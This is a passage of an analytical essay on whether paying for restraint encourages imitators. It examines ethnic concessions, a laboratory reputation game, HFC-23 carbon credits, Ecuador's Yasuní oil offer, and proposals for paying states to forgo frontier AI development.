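Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, tried to explain the disagreement with data on 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013. They recorded 296 concessions, in which a group gained either regional self-rule or a share of the national government. They tested whether each concession made the country's other groups more likely to rebel over territory, assuming its influence halved every three years. A conflict counted if it caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

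Bormann and Savun found that concessions led to further rebellions only when the government had granted them after fighting, and only among groups that lacked political power themselves. When one group won self-rule after a war, groups with neither self-rule nor a place in government became a little over 2.5 percentage points more likely to rebel in the first year. This effect almost disappeared within ten years. When a group won a share of government through war, groups outside the government became just under two points more likely to rebel. Bormann and Savun found no sign that concessions to groups that had not fought caused further rebellions, although such concessions might still have encouraged peaceful demands.

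The effect is real but not large. If four excluded groups are watching, an increase of 2.5 percentage points for each adds up to about one extra rebellion for every ten concessions in the first year. The effect then fades, so the total stays well below one extra rebellion per concession.

A government's choice of whom to reward can shape later demands, as it did in India. In the 1950s Nehru's government made concessions on language-based states only to moderates who rejected violence. More groups made demands, but they did not organize armed revolts. In the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began negotiating with extremists to weaken rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread across the northeast. In 1989 a rebel leader from the Bodo minority said that the government would negotiate "only with those groups that show their force". As proof, he named three armed groups that had already won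 agreements. Researchers rarely find a claimant who says so plainly that he learned from someone else's reward, and no comparable statement has emerged from the nuclear cases. But a rebel leader has an obvious interest in blaming the government for his choice of violence.

Governments do not grant concessions at random, which weakens the statistical evidence. A government that gives in after a war may be visibly weak, and other groups might have rebelled even without the concession. Bormann and Savun partly answer this objection by showing that further rebellions were especially likely when the government had defeated the rebels and then granted them self-rule anyway, but less likely when the rebels had won. If visible weakness were the main cause, one would expect the reverse.

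The findings also depend on the period. Concessions of self-rule encouraged rebellion mostly before 1990, and concessions of a share in government did so only after 1990. This helps explain why Forsberg found no effect, but it also raises the possibility that the authors fitted their conditions to the known results. For self-rule, the contrast between concessions made before fighting and those made after it is statistically weak, so another dataset could well overturn it.

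Bormann and Hammond (2016), in *A Slippery Slope*, argue that an ongoing civil war gives other ethnic groups in the same country reasons and opportunities to rebel. A government that refuses concessions and fights one minority as a warning to the others may therefore provoke some of them to rebel. Studies that compare concessions with peace will miss this effect.

### The chain-store game in the laboratory

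Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, could control what each participant knew. Students at Princeton played the game described earlier, with each defender facing a series of either four or eight entrants. One defender in three was "committed" and always earned more by fighting. The rest were weak and earned 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 if they let the entrant in and 70 if they fought. Entrants didn't know which kind of defender they faced, but they could see how it had treated earlier entrants.

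A weak defender scored 90 points fewer by fighting than by backing down, but 140 more for each later entrant it deterred, so deterring one entrant more than made up for one fight. These payoffs favored refusal much more than those in the earlier nuclear example, where a refusal had to deter more than two other states to be worthwhile.

With eight entrants, the theory predicted that the first three would stay out because weak defenders would always fight them. With four, weak defenders had less to gain from a reputation, so it predicted that they would back down more often and that about 36 percent of entrants would challenge a defender that had not yet given in. But the students played both versions in much the same way. Most weak defenders gave in to the first entrant, and contrary to the prediction, they did so more often with eight entrants than with four. Most first entrants also challenged,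 and with four entrants more than 80 percent of them did.

Reputation began to matter after that. Entrants were much more likely to challenge a defender that had backed down before, and from the third entrant on they tended to avoid defenders that had not. Weak defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more in later ones. Many kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant, when a reputation could deter only one more. When Tingley and Walter ran a version with a single entrant, weak defenders chose to fight only 8 percent of the time, so those in the longer game were not fighting for its own sake.

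The students played the whole series four times and improved with practice. "It took a while to figure out," one wrote about the value of fighting early. But even in the last series, weak defenders facing eight entrants gave in to the first one about half the time. Nearly half of all defenders never tried to build a reputation, and some gave as their reason that 160 points is more than 70.

The experiment supports the fear of imitation in one respect, because people press harder when they can see that someone has given in. It gives less support to the idea that a payer can prevent this by standing firm at the start, since most first entrants challenged anyway. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) found similar behavior in an earlier experiment with eight entrants.

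The main objection is that the game's rules made a concession unusually informative. A committed defender had no reason to back down, so any defender that did was almost certainly weak, and would be just as weak against the next entrant. A real government's concession usually reveals much less. Tingley and Walter also warn that students in a laboratory differ greatly from heads of state.

### How weapons programs compare

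A kidnapping takes only a few armed people, and in Argentina a single ransom could bring in $1 million or more. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about thirty bank robberies to raise that much. A rebellion gets people killed and can destroy the group that starts it. In the laboratory, a bad decision cost a few cents. A nuclear program takes years, costs billions of dollars and may bring sanctions or air strikes. Imitation seems to become rarer as threats become harder and riskier to carry out, falling from about one new kidnapping per concession to well under one new rebellion. These are rough estimates of different things, but they suggest that payments would lead to new weapons programs even less often.

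Rebellion is the closest comparison to building a bomb in how much it demands of those who attempt it, and the ethnic groups in Bormann and Savun's study that responded to concessions already had a grievance. The nuclear equivalent would be a state with its own reasons to want a bomb. If such states behaved like those groups, that would support Volpe's advice to pay a state before it has built a plant.

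The number of possible claimants is also much smaller in the nuclear case. Almost anyone with a gun can become a kidnapper, and the countries in Bormann and Savun's data have about six ethnic groups each. Volpe found only seven governments that had bargained with enrichment or reprocessing technology over several decades. With so few possible claimants, even a strong temptation leads few states to start programs, and a payer can judge each case separately, as Washington did with India and Pakistan. In theory, fewer claimants should also make a reputation for refusing less valuable, although the students fought about as readily with four entrants as with eight.

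Bluffing is harder to compare across these cases. Kidnappers can usually prove that they hold someone, but impostors have still profited. During the Lebanon hostage crisis, two con men who claimed to be in touch with the captors persuaded the Church of England to make a down payment. Separatists can exaggerate their strength until the government tests it in battle. Inspectors can expose a fake enrichment plant, but they can't disprove a minister's hints about a future one. The entrants in Tingley and Walter's game could only challenge or stay out, so they had no way to bluff. The datasets on hostages and rebellions record abductions and battles, not empty threats, so they provide almost no evidence about bluffing.

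## Payments to pollute less or to leave oil in the ground

Refrigerant factories provide better evidence about exaggeration than kidnappings or rebellions do, because a United Nations carbon market paid the factories to destroy a waste gas and required them to report how much of it they made.

### Why a waste gas became valuable

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for nonstick plastic. Factories make it from chloroform and hydrogen fluoride, and the process also yields a little HFC-23, a waste gas with no major commercial use. According to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) paper *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011), the HFC-23 typically amounts to 1.4 to 4 percent of the HCFC-22 by weight. The carbon market counted one ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries commonly vented the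 gas because an incinerator cost money and earned nothing.

That changed with the Clean Development Mechanism, which governments created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. Rich countries could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in poorer ones. Each credit represented one ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas, kept out of the air. Destroying HFC-23 cost about 20 to 50 cents per credit. Credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

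Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tons of refrigerant and 300 tons of waste gas in a year. At $1 a kilogram, the refrigerant sells for $10 million. Destroying the gas earns about 3 million credits after transaction costs, worth $30 million at $10 each. Halving the waste would lose the factory $15 million in credits. The factory could profit from making refrigerant nobody wanted, as long as the credits were worth more than the cost of producing it.

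Nineteen factories joined, including eleven in China and five in India. They received more than 540 million credits, around a third of all credits the mechanism issued.

The danger was obvious early on. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, warned that an early version of the rules was likely to raise global emissions considerably. Later versions set three limits:

- A factory could earn credits only on as much refrigerant as it had made in its best recent year between 2000 and 2004.
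- The waste that counted could not exceed 3 percent of that output, or the factory's own lowest rate in those years if that was less.
- Only factories that had already operated for at least three years in that period could take part.

### How the factories responded

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it. The amount of refrigerant they made also seemed to depend mainly on the credit rules.

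The pattern is easiest to see at individual factories. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), in which the campaign group CDM Watch asked the UN to tighten the rules, describes a Chinese factory that had used up its production limit for the year and could earn no more credits. Its waste fell to 1.1 percent of output, well below the rate when credits were available. *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”*, by the mechanism's technical advisers, the CDM Methodologies Panel, confirms that the low rate lasted from December 2008 to April 2009. The factory was making refrigerant at its usual pace, so a change in output does not explain the drop.

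Another factory made 15 to 20 tons of refrigerant a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down. It resumed on May 1, the first day of its next crediting year. The panel counted twelve factories that stopped production at the limit, six that exceeded it and two that stayed below it.

Some of this has innocent explanations. In November 2010 the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* noted that owners might schedule annual maintenance for the weeks after they reached the limit. The summary accepted CDM Watch's account of particular factories but found that others did the opposite. Fourteen of the nineteen factories had their highest output in the last year of the baseline period, as one would expect if owners were raising their future limits. But demand for refrigerant was also growing quickly, so the panel called the evidence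 inconclusive.

The scheme may have harmed the climate less than its critics thought. Carbon Pulse describes a study by RFF, an American research institute, that found substantial excess credits at some factories and large uncredited reductions at others. The two may have roughly canceled out, though that would not change how the factories responded when their incentives changed.

### Russia removes the limits

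Two Russian chemical works provide stronger evidence. They earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulfur hexafluoride, an even more potent greenhouse gas, under Joint Implementation, a related scheme for countries with their own emissions targets. The projects covering HFC-23 at first used limits like those in the Clean Development Mechanism, but dropped them in June 2011, with effect from January 2010.

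Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, report that waste at these projects jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011 and stayed high. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per ton of product rather than from higher output. They estimate that the two factories received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66 to 79 percent of those issued for the periods without limits. The new rules are by far the most likely cause, because the jump coincided with the change in rules and the factories themselves stayed the same.

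Reported sulfur hexafluoride waste at one of the plants rose from 2 percent of useful output to 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. But Kollmuss and colleagues note that the project began only in 2011 or 2012 and claimed credits for those years retroactively. The owners may have anticipated the credits, or the reports may have overstated the waste. The two HFC-23 projects also at times reported burning more gas than they had produced, and their auditor failed to notice. Paying by the ton makes exaggeration easier to detect only if someone independent checks the reported amounts.

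### Who could claim, and who could not

Most of this behavior came from existing factories, which inflated the harm they were paid to prevent. This is closer to feigned interest than to new entry, although much of the extra gas was real. The scheme provides little evidence about whether payment attracts newcomers, because governments had excluded new factories to prevent the entry that the theory of subsidies predicts.

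New factories opened anyway. Developing countries used about 350,000 tons of HCFC-22 in 2005 and 558,000 in 2009, according to the UNFCCC paper, as demand grew for both refrigerant and plastics. Comparing the number of factories before and after the credits began could therefore overstate the credits' effect. But some owners may have hoped to qualify for credits later, since governments discussed admitting new factories for years without reaching agreement.

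The exclusion also left new factories with no financial reason to destroy their gas. In 2011 the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* reported that seven or eight Chinese factories outside the scheme were still venting it. The agency, a campaign group, wanted to abolish the credits.

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a reply to Schneider's article of the same name, argued that a payer could not be trusted to keep newcomers out. Suppose a company can build a factory that emits 100 tons of gas without an incinerator and 10 tons with one, or invest in something else that emits 5. The factory is worth building only if it earns credits. The UN board would prefer the other investment, but once the factory is running, the board has to choose between 100 tons and 10, so it grants the credits. The company foresees this and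 builds the factory, and emissions are 10 tons instead of 5.

This has the same structure as Selten's chain-store game, with the board in place of the chain, and it also depends on certainty that the board will give in. Calel thought repeating the game would not help, because a developer who always builds does best.

Governments kept new HFC-23 factories out of the scheme even while those factories polluted. This may be partly because many governments had to agree to admit them, so a deadlock had the same effect as a refusal. The harm from one more factory was also small and spread across the world, unlike the danger from a new nuclear program. Cut-off dates work best when the payer can tolerate the harm it refuses to pay to prevent.

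### Paying for less than the full harm

The CDM Executive Board suspended the HFC-23 rules in November 2010 and adopted a stricter version a year later (*CDM EB 65 Press Highlights*, 2011). The Environmental Investigation Agency said the revision cut the number of credits by two-thirds. The stricter rules did not apply to crediting periods already under way, so most factories kept earning credits at the old rate.

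CDM Watch had proposed going much further by crediting waste only up to 0.2 percent of refrigerant output, far below what any factory had achieved. In the earlier example, credit income would fall from $30 million to $2 million. That is still about seven times the cost of running the incinerator, so the factory would keep destroying the gas. But its engineers could halve the waste without losing any credits, and the factory would have much less reason to make unwanted refrigerant.

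Setting payment this far below the actual harm removes most of the reward for exaggerating, but the payer has to know roughly what restraint costs. The UN could estimate the price of running an incinerator, but it is much harder to put a monetary value on a government's reasons for wanting a bomb. Baselines also work best when they cover years that ended before anyone knew those years would count. The HFC-23 baseline ran until 2004, and by then critics were already discussing the rules.

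The European Union, whose members had been the largest buyers, banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market starting in 2013. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) argued that the factories' past earnings should be enough to pay for destroying the gas. A campaigner's calculation, quoted in Meng's *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas*, supports this: China's 256 million credits were worth more than €1.6 billion even at a record low price, while destroying the gas had cost about €43.5 million.

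In November 2011 a Chinese finance official, Xie Fei, said that without credits the factories would stop incinerating the gas. Some news reports called this blackmail. Xie told Meng that he had made no threat and had only passed on the companies' views. His prediction was at least partly right. *New Environmental Mystery* (Environmental Investigation Agency, 2020) reports that in 2013 investigators found companies in India and China venting the gas or preparing to.

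Governments later amended the treaty that protects the ozone layer to require destruction of the gas. But *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) estimates that global emissions in 2023 were five times the level reported for 2021. Scientists can detect the excess in the atmosphere, but they cannot tell from a global total which factories are responsible.

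### Ecuador's offer

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, asked other countries to pay Ecuador to leave almost a billion barrels of oil in the ground beneath Yasuní National Park, an exceptionally rich part of the Amazon rainforest. Ecuador wanted $3.6 billion, about half the oil's market value, according to Amazon Watch. The group estimated that leaving the oil would avoid around 410 million tons of carbon dioxide, at about $9 a ton. Many HFC-23 credits had sold for more, although destroying that gas cost almost nothing. The United Nations Development Program was to run the fund and invest the money in renewable energy and efficiency.

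Germany's parliament declared its support for the plan in 2008, according to World Rainforest Movement's *Ecuador defending the Yasuni initiative to conserve biodiversity*, and the development minister at the time also favored it. Dirk Niebel, who became minister in 2009, refused to contribute.

Niebel's ministry feared setting a precedent and expected other countries with oil, gas or gold to ask for similar payments, DW reported. A senior official told the broadcaster, "We don't pay for not drilling for oil." In DW's *Ecuadorian Oil*, a spokesman said the ministry wanted active policies from its partners and did not want to "pay them to do nothing". The UN agency replied that the fund would pay for plenty of activity.

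Niebel had other objections besides precedent. Energia.gr's *Germany won't contribute to Ecuador nature-for-oil plan* reports that he complained that Ecuador had not explained how it would guarantee never to drill, and that no other donor had come forward. He also doubted that the plan was better than existing programs such as REDD, which pays countries to reduce deforestation. REDD also rewards countries for not doing something, so the ministry's objection to paying for inaction was hardly consistent. But a general program gives the payer standard terms to offer the next claimant, whereas other countries could have cited a special deal for Ecuador as a precedent.

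The fear of imitators was reasonable in one respect, since an oil state could copy Ecuador far more easily than a government could copy North Korea. It would need only a known oil field and a statement that it might drill. But a payer could still have turned down weak claims. Supporters of the plan hoped for imitators, because each genuine one would keep more oil in the ground.

Correa gave up in August 2013. By then Ecuador had received only about $13 million, less than half a percent of its $3.6 billion target. Pledges were considerably larger, but still a small fraction of the target. Ecuador's ambassador to Germany, Jorge Jurado, said in *Ecology and Interests* that Germany's withdrawal had contributed "very significantly" to the failure. That explanation was convenient for his government. The political scientist Pamela Martin also examined Correa's part in the collapse.

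Correa had always said that Ecuador would drill if the money did not come. When an interviewer asked Jurado whether this was environmental blackmail, he said Ecuador had been open about it since 2007 (REDD-Monitor, *Ecuador plans to drill for oil in the Yasuni National Park*, 2013). The threat was sincere, since the field began producing oil in 2016. Donors waited too long, facing much the same choice as Harstad's forest buyer, who has little reason to pay while the trees are still standing.

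There is little evidence that other states copied Ecuador. Thomas Brose, director of the environmental network Climate Alliance, told DW that Peru, Bolivia and Guatemala were considering similar projects. Brose was arguing for the plan and gave no details, and there is no good evidence that any of the three later made a similar offer. Saudi Arabia has argued in UN climate talks since the 1990s that oil exporters deserve compensation for income they lose to climate policies, but that demand is older than the Yasuní plan and concerns lost sales, not oil left in the ground.

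The German ministry may still have been right that paying Ecuador would encourage other countries to make similar demands, even though few did. Ecuador never received a payment large enough to encourage them, so nobody knows how many would have followed. The effect of refusing to pay is clearer, since Ecuador went on to drill for the oil.

In August 2023, after seven years of production, about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop drilling in the field. A donor negotiating with President Correa in 2010 could not have known that voters would one day agree to leave oil in the ground without the $3.6 billion he was asking for or any other foreign payment.

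## Would paying for AI restraint spread demands for payment?

Ecuador asked for money, but most proposals for AI would reward restraint at least partly with the technology. These proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which companies train on many thousands of specialized chips. A government can hold back by limiting what companies train on its territory or by not trying to build a frontier AI industry. In return, it might receive access to other countries' models, chips to run them on, or a share of the profits.

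### Who has proposed payment, and for what

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that the United States and its allies lead a group of countries that would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from spreading. The countries that gained most from AI would help the others, partly to compensate them for accepting the rules. Recipients could choose among cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing power for running them, and cash. Membership would be open to most states willing to follow the rules, so a country would not need its own AI program to qualify.

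*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen 2024) is more explicit that sharing would be a trade. The United States might give allies supervised access to unreleased models in return for help keeping weaponized AI from spreading. It might give rivals AI tools that are useful mainly for defense if they stop some high-risk development. Justen doubts that such benefits would persuade a state to give up its whole advanced AI program. For that, the United States might have to share power, for example by handing over the weights of its best models (the numbers that make up a trained model) or giving the other state a veto over how the United States uses those models.

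In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues write that leading countries could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the proceeds. They suggest making access conditional on joining safety agreements. But they also describe motives for sharing that are unrelated to restraint, such as helping poorer countries grow and develop their own AI industries. A payer that wanted to help countries develop AI industries would be helping them to build, which makes it harder to convince other countries that the reward is for not building.

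*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency check how each country regulates frontier AI, and that only countries that pass be allowed to import the most advanced chips in large numbers. They would still pay for the chips, and they could go on training frontier models under supervision. This reward is therefore closer to India's exemption from the nuclear export rules than to a payment for giving something up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review, reports that other treaty proposals offer joint research laboratories or threaten to restrict trade in AI products with countries that stay out.

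### Whether the proposals foresee the problem

Justen appears to be the only one of these writers to say directly that states might build in order to be paid. Justen warns that if governments expect large American benefits for slowing their AI development, they may speed it up first to gain bargaining power. The warning is a single sentence, with no example or estimate. Justen thinks good policy design and diplomacy can probably deal with such risks, but offers no specific remedy.

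Justen also lists other risks involving third states. Countries that receive less than others may resent it and would presumably demand the same. A generous offer might also convince onlookers that AI is the key technology of the future, and they might then start programs to get AI rather than to be paid to stop. Nuclear payments could hardly have had this effect, since every government already knew what nuclear weapons could do.

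O'Keefe worries more that a country might take the shared chips and models and then leave the agreement. Dennis and colleagues worry mainly about misuse, racing and coercion. Scholefield and colleagues discuss incentives but don't mention the danger that states will build to receive them.

Neither Justen nor O'Keefe describes a government that has asked to be paid for holding back. But both wrote in 2024, and a government could have asked since then or in private. For now, arguments about whether payment would spread such demands have to rely on reasoning and comparisons with other fields.

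### Agreements that would pay little

Some designs rely mostly on denying chips to countries that refuse to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Members would ban the largest training runs, allow inspections of their chips, and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. A holdout that pressed ahead would face sanctions and then, if necessary, efforts to disrupt its program. The paper also mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as ways to attract members, but these are a small part of the plan.

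A third state watching this coalition would learn that starting a program brings trouble rather than money. But the coalition might struggle to stay this firm. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted without worldwide enforcement, the next closest country would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years. A holdout that came close to catching up would be extremely dangerous, and the coalition might decide that paying it was better than sabotage or war. Ambitious governments could foresee this, much as Calel's factory owner could foresee that the UN board would relent.

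Other writers think states need little persuasion to stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built, which would harm both states. If the harm is large enough compared with the prize, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does.

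The model contains no payments, but adding one shows that the laggard would accept less to pause if both states expected a catastrophe to be worse. Suppose the winner takes the whole prize and the stronger state would win about 73 percent of the time if both raced or both paused. With little uncertainty about the technology, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that the leader prefers a joint pause if its loss from a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times the value of the prize. The laggard has less to lose by gambling, so it prefers a joint pause only if its loss would be at least 2.8 times that value. If both expect a loss equal to the value of the prize, the laggard will race unless it receives about 17 percent of that value. If they expect a loss of twice the value, 7 percent is enough, and at 2.8 times the laggard will pause without payment. Even after paying the 17 percent, the leader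 would do better than in a race.

A laggard that fears catastrophe therefore has a reason to hide its fear. Even if it would have paused without payment, it can ask for 17 percent by acting less worried than it is. In AI, feigned interest may take the form of pretending to be indifferent to risk, which is easy to do and which no inspector can check. Governments that have already signed alarmed declarations would find the pretence harder to keep up. Roussel and colleagues cite such declarations, along with opinion polls, as evidence that concern is rising. They also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two players, and third states would create that situation.

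### How many states could make a credible threat

Few countries could credibly threaten to build frontier AI. According to Dennis and colleagues, in January 2025 the United States and China hosted most of the companies developing the most advanced models, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to join them. These five countries are about as few as the seven governments Volpe found bargaining with nuclear technology, so a payer could judge each claim separately here too.

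Chips, electricity and staff all limit how many states could credibly threaten to build advanced AI. Belfield expected the cost of a single frontier training run to reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars, and thought that by 2030 one might need as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, while each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' lists has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI research. A government with money but no chip supplier has about as little leverage as South Korea had in 1975.

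The number of candidates for payment could grow quickly, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $370 million in three years. If the leading countries stopped while research continued elsewhere, more countries could reach the leaders' level every year. This is one reason the draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Costs did not fall nearly this fast in the nuclear cases. A newcomer can also download a capable model and try to improve it instead of starting from nothing.

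### The price of a threat

Announcing a national AI program takes almost no money or effort, and it attracts less attention than a nuclear feasibility study in a country with no reactors. Many governments want an AI industry for ordinary economic reasons, so an announcement reveals little about whether a government wants to be paid.

A real AI program may also be a cheaper threat than a real enrichment plant, because it can earn money. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A government that builds a data center may earn back most of the cost from ordinary customers. If it only has to agree not to train frontier models there, it can keep both the data center and the payment, as India kept its weapons. Even a small chance of payment could then make the project worthwhile, and cost would protect payers from imitators less than it does in the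 nuclear case.

A government that can profit from a data center may well build one whether or not anyone has been paid to stop, so payment is less likely to be the reason a program began. After a deal with one country, the number of national AI programs would probably rise, and critics could easily blame the deal for programs that would have started anyway.

### Verifying capacity that a state leaves unused

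Inspectors could fairly easily tell a real frontier program from one that has only been announced, because, as Belfield notes, frontier training requires huge, expensive, visible sites. Checking restraint is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell which. Their proposed treaty would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of recent years, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a country could hide a forbidden cluster much more easily than a centrifuge plant.

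It is even harder to know what a country would have built without the payment. A government with 100,000 chips could say that it had planned to buy a million. The carbon market dealt with this problem by capping credits at factories' past output, but AI capacity grows too fast for past levels to remain a fair guide. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a country's computing power doubles every six months, which would turn 100,000 chips into the equivalent of 1.6 million in two years. At that rate, the government's initially absurd claim could seem modest by the end of the talks.

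Gan mainly studies what happens to a pause between two rivals when their computing power keeps growing. In the central example, a follower six months behind a paused leader would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause. If it resumed two years later, with more chips on both sides and the same gap between their models, it would need less than six months. The leader would then have less time to detect cheating and respond, so monitoring must become more intensive and expensive. In this example, voluntary cooperation can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

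These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of real countries. But if Gan is right about the direction, a restrained state's chips become more threatening while it keeps the agreement. Other governments could conclude that they would benefit from collecting chips before negotiating. Iran's experience between 2005 and 2013 might have suggested the same about centrifuges.

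### Companies as claimants

Private companies train most frontier models, so they might also ask for compensation. A company that had built a data center for a model it was no longer allowed to train could point to a real loss. Most existing proposals would instead have companies pay. Dennis and colleagues, for example, discuss the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to donate part of their profits if these became enormous.

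Governments can usually restrain companies on their own territory by law, without paying them. Under Belfield's plan, a company that refused oversight could not assemble enough advanced chips for a frontier model. The company's bargaining power comes mainly from the possibility of moving to another country. O'Keefe notes that states may relax their rules to attract capital and talent, and Belfield imagines "compute havens" similar to tax havens. A small country with no AI researchers could invite in a foreign company and quickly acquire AI development that it could offer to restrain for payment.

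Paying companies directly would probably attract more imitators than paying states. Few states could demand payment, but investors can found a new company in weeks. If a government paid for every large model a company agreed not to train, it would encourage investors to start companies with ambitious training plans, much as Baumol and Oates expected a pollution subsidy to attract new factories. A payer could avoid this by dealing only with governments and leaving companies to domestic law, but each government would then have a reason to demand compensation for its companies' losses as well as its own.

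### Paying in computing power

The form of payment matters more in AI than in most of the earlier cases, because the most attractive rewards also help the recipient build AI. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modeled a race between a leader and a laggard to use a technology before either has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. Dennis and colleagues point out that, on this model, sharing technology narrows the gap, which improves the laggard's chance of winning and may draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

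This would be new entry without any plan to extort money. The recipient might accept the payment in good faith and later find that it had become capable enough to compete. If the payment was in chips, the payer would be adding to the danger it had paid to reduce. In Gan's scenario, a follower with the leader's computing power, but models six months behind, catches up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

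The recipient's neighbors might also worry, as Pakistan did after India's deal, that the reward would end up strengthening a rival's armed forces. Some would ask for chips of their own, and the payer could not easily dismiss those requests as greed.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) offers a partial answer. In its model, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep this bargain without outside enforcement. But when being ahead is very valuable, as it may well be in AI, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range.

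Payers could also offer safer forms of AI. Justen suggests models built for a single purpose such as health care, models one to three generations behind the best, or access that the owner deliberately slows down. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. This is promising for countries that mainly want the economic benefits, but it would do little for a government that wants AI for its armed forces or fears depending on Washington. Paying in cash avoids handing over technology, but the recipient can spend the money on chips unless sellers refuse.

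### The threshold applied to an AI deal

In the earlier nuclear example, the harm from refusing was three times the payment, so refusing was better only if paying would lead more than two other states to demand payment. Suppose the same ratio holds for AI. Arvenia has the chips and engineers to train a frontier model, and a $10 billion package would persuade it to stop. Refusing would do $30 billion of harm to the state asked to pay, counting the risk of an accident and the cost of racing to stay ahead.

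Paying looks reasonable if only countries with real capacity to build can claim. Suppose five other countries could make a similar threat, and each has a one in five chance of doing so after seeing Arvenia paid. On average, the payment then attracts one more claimant, bringing the total cost to $20 billion.

This result could reverse if announcing a program is easy. Suppose 40 countries could announce one, ten of them do so after seeing the payment, and the payer cannot tell which are serious. Paying all ten as well as Arvenia would cost $110 billion. But if inspecting each of the ten costs half a billion dollars and shows that nine have nothing to give up, the total falls to $25 billion, and paying is again cheaper than refusing.

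The threshold also depends on the form of payment. A company can often give one more country access to an existing model at little extra cost. If each country's package costs the payer only $2 billion, refusing is better only if paying would attract more than 14 other claimants. This seems to strongly favor paying in model access, unless the access makes recipients more dangerous. If each package also does $5 billion of harm by strengthening its recipient, the total cost per country is $7 billion, and refusing is better if paying would attract at least four other claimants.

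The $30 billion is the least certain of these figures. For a country far behind the frontier, the harm from refusing might be only $5 billion, so a $10 billion payment would be a mistake even if it attracted no imitators. For a country that might cause a worldwide catastrophe, the harm could be so large that paying would be worthwhile despite almost any number of imitators. Experts disagree too much about the danger to settle on a figure, so two reasonable governments could make opposite decisions about the same claimant.

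### One published offer to every country

The simplest way to stop countries from starting AI programs in order to be paid to stop is to offer every country the same reward for restraint, whether or not it has a program to give up. O'Keefe's plan is close to this. A country would gain nothing by starting a program or hinting at one, because it could get the same reward just by joining. The payer could let countries choose among benefits of equal value, since some benefits would be of little use to some countries. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so many countries might prefer power lines or cash to AI models.

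The main cost is overpayment. Suppose 100 countries join and each receives benefits that cost the payer $100 million a year, for a total of $10 billion. If only five of them could ever have built frontier AI, $9.5 billion goes to countries that never could have. If the five want $1 billion a year each, the offer won't satisfy them, and paying everyone that much would cost $100 billion. Separate deals with the five would cost $5 billion, but the other countries would see that making a threat earns ten times as much as good behavior.

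Overpaying for AI restraint is less wasteful than overpaying in Verdier's nuclear model, because donors have other reasons to help poor countries use AI. But donors may not have the money or the will. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN target for foreign aid in 2023, so recipients could reasonably doubt a much larger promise.

The offer also works only if the payer never improves it for a holdout. A country that expects a better offer next year will wait, as Saudi Arabia did. An equal-terms clause like the Emirates' would make each exception more expensive. A universal offer therefore suits the many countries with little capacity better than the few that could do the most harm.

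### A cut-off date for eligibility

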